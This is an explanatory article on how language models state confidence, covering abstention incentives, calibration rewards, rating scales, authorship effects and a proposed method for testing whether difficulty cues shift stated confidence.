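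A stated confidence target leaves less room for interpretation than "be careful" or "say so if you don't know". It also lets researchers test a model's confidence without asking it for a number. If a model answers a question at a target of 75% but declines it at 90%, its confidence should lie between the two, so 75% to 90% of such answers should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. However, the target fixes only the threshold, so a "hard" label could still lower the confidence that the model compares with it.

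GPT-4o partly followed the stated thresholds in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, while the models Wang and colleagues tested barely reacted to penalties alone. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) announced a reward for abstaining in addition to penalties. Their prompt also asked for a confidence score and included five principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. If the model abstained, a second prompt required its best guess, which showed whether abstaining had avoided an error.

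On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects, the effect of a plain invitation to say "I don't know" varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. With the full I-CALM prompt, they answered 71%, 56% and 45%, respectively.

The models weren't calculating the break-even point, though. With rewards of α for a right answer and γ for abstaining, and a penalty of β for a wrong answer, a model should answer when

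p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

The table shows what GPT-5 mini did under four sets of payoffs, without the five principles.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Should answer above | Errors among answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
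| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 28.5% | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold should have made the model abstain on almost every question, but it had no visible effect. A hundredfold reward for abstaining did make the model more cautious, but it still gave most of its right answers when it should have given none. The reward may have had more effect than the penalty because a large reward next to "I don't know" draws attention to that option.

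For GPT-5 mini, both the principles and the payoffs mainly moved the threshold for abstaining. Zong and colleagues conclude that the principles direct abstention towards likely errors. They measure this by adding the share of wrong answers withheld to the share of right answers kept, and the sum rose when they added the principles. But that sum also changes when only the threshold moves. The signal detection measure d′ separates better targeting of errors from a change in threshold. It was 1.23 without the principles and 1.22 with them, and it stayed between 1.22 and 1.32 across the four payoff schemes.

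Users can also filter answers by stated confidence, which has the practical advantage that they, rather than the model, set the threshold. When Zong and colleagues kept the 56% of GPT-5 mini's answers with the highest stated confidence, 32.3% of those were wrong, compared with 35.5% of the answers it gave under the I-CALM prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the I-CALM prompt did better, with 51.5% of answers wrong compared with 57.1% under filtering.

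### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can target stated confidence directly. A common reward combines correctness with a penalty taken from the Brier score:

R = z − (c − z)²

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². This is highest when c = p, and its value there is p². A model therefore gains both from stating its true chance and from raising it, so it has no incentive to give bad answers just to be predictable.

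Training with this reward can leave a model's confidence nearly constant. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on two mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. During training, calibration error fell but AUROC didn't improve. The model shifted between a few high confidence values without learning to give the lower ones to answers that were more likely to be wrong.

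The cause is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Before training, three models stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their responses, and they used the same few high values for right and wrong answers. If a model says "40%" in one response out of 50, then 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no such response, and training on those groups can't reveal that 40% would have earned more. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove a more general version. The push towards any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it:

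push towards value i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − average u)

Here πᵢ is the probability of stating value i and uᵢ is the average calibration reward for stating it.

Their remedy is to train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for right responses and 30% for wrong ones, which still averages 60%. They include equal numbers of responses for each target value so that the model trains on the whole range. They train it to imitate the reasoning only in right responses. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

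Training a model with a calibration reward doesn't guarantee that its confidence will resist cues that were absent from training. Developers could attach "easy" and "hard" labels to the training questions at random, so that reacting to a label would lower the reward. But a model trained only on random labels would learn to ignore truthful ones too. To prevent this, the training data would need to include both informative and uninformative labels, with context that lets the model tell them apart.

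### The scale and the supposed author

The confidence a model states also depends on choices that look like formatting. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

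A scale from 0 to 20 worked better in every model. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about correctness the confidence scores captured, with 1 as the ideal. The shorter scale raised this measure from 0.92 to 0.95 in GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gains are modest but require no extra effort. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worst.

When Dai and Wang used a confidence scale from 60 to 100, the models adapted poorly and still gave values near the top. If a model answers 90 out of habit, that is 90% of the way up a scale from 0 to 100 but only 75% of the way up a scale from 60 to 100. A researcher who converts both answers to the same range would see a 15-point drop even though the evidence hadn't changed. Comparisons between cues should therefore use the same scale throughout.

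The apparent author of an answer affects stated confidence more. Sanz-Guerrero showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and 27 points higher on a verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 11 and 22 points.

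Authorship carried no information about whether an answer was correct in this experiment, because the models rated all four options for each question, whether or not they would have chosen them. In ordinary use it carries some, because a model normally writes the answer it finds most likely, and that answer deserves more confidence than a random option. The design also favours the remedy of presenting answers as the user's. Three of the four options are wrong, and the models' confidence in the four added up to well over 100%, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Smaller differences in the same direction appeared on open-ended questions, so the remedy is worth trying, but users should check it on their own questions first.

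Other changes to the prompt have mostly worked poorly. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several on small models answering questions about medical images. It reports that only one, asking for several guesses with a probability for each, consistently improved calibration. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports that asking a small Gemma model to reason step by step reduced calibration error on three datasets but did not consistently improve AUROC.

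### A check with three frames

Anyone with a set of questions and an answer key can measure how far a difficulty cue moves a model:

1. Ask each question without a cue and save the answer. Kim and Kang note that most studies of confidence prompts don't hold the answer fixed in this way.
2. In fresh conversations, ask for confidence in the saved answer after a neutral sentence, after "This question is easy" and after "This question is very hard". Keep the scale and the apparent author the same.
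3. For each question, subtract the lowest of the three values from the highest, and average these spreads. Report the average for each frame as well, to show the direction.
4. Repeat the neutral version with different wording, to see how much confidence changes without any cue.
5. Have the model answer the questions again under each frame, with abstention forbidden, to find out whether the frame changes accuracy.
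6. Let the model abstain, with a stated confidence target and the matching penalty, and count how often it answers under each frame.

The fourth step matters because harmless rewording also changes stated confidence. Xia and colleagues scored how stable stated confidence was, with 1 as the most stable. The score averaged 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. In *Look It Up* (2025), confidence scores from two equivalent requests correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 in GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model. Correlation isn't enough for this check, because it would still be perfect if a "hard" label lowered every confidence score by 20 points.

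Here is an invented set of results:

| | "Easy" | Neutral | "Very hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model must answer | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| Average stated confidence | 85% | 78% | 62% |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Questions answered at a 75% target | 73% | 70% | 66% |

Average confidence differs by 23 points between the labels while accuracy hardly changes, so the model is highly sensitive to the cue. Calibration appears best under the "very hard" label only because the cue happens to offset the model's usual overconfidence. On easier questions, the same label would make the model underconfident. The label also didn't help the model recognize its errors, as measured by AUROC.

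The share of questions answered moved by only seven points, which suggests that the label affected what the model stated more than what it did. One target can't establish this, because few questions may have confidence near 75%, so testing several targets would give a better comparison. Models often ignore penalties that exist only in the prompt, so it also helps to limit how often the model can abstain, for example by letting it pass only 20 of 100 questions to a person. This forces the model to pick the answers it is least confident in, which should be those with the lowest stated confidence, but it can't show whether confidence rose or fell overall.

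The check also needs a case in which confidence *should* change, such as when the prompt includes a relevant article or a truthful statement of the model's success rate on similar questions. If confidence doesn't vary with this information or with irrelevant cues, the method is insensitive to evidence as well as noise.

### Averaging over frames

If "easy" raises confidence and "hard" lowers it, averaging the confidence a model states under each label might cancel the cue's effect. No published test seems to have done this with difficulty labels, but Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) did it in *SteerConf* with instructions about how confident to be. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 each question under five prompts, from very cautious to very confident. The most cautious prompt told the model to "assign low confidence to most of your answers".

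They then multiplied the average confidence by two measures of agreement:

final confidence = μ × (share of the five answers that agree) × 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ is the mean of the five confidence values and σ their standard deviation. Suppose all five answers agree and the values are 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The mean is 74%, the standard deviation is 21.5 points, and the final confidence is 57%. A model whose confidence changes a lot under instruction thus gets a lower score.

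The method improved calibration and discrimination on seven benchmarks, but only partly through averaging. Both multipliers are at most 1, so the formula can't raise the mean, and lowering it improves calibration when models are overconfident, as these older ones were. The very cautious prompt alone produced large gains for GPT-3.5 on a counting task.

Averaging works best when errors are independent. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites psychological studies in which the average of two estimates from one person was more accurate than a single estimate. But averaging across frames doesn't remove an error that all the frames share. In the invented example, the model's accuracy is 60%. Its confidence is 78% under the neutral frame and averages 75% over the three frames, which is only slightly closer. A user with a few hundred graded answers would probably gain more by rescaling the neutral frame's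 confidence values to match how often the model was right.
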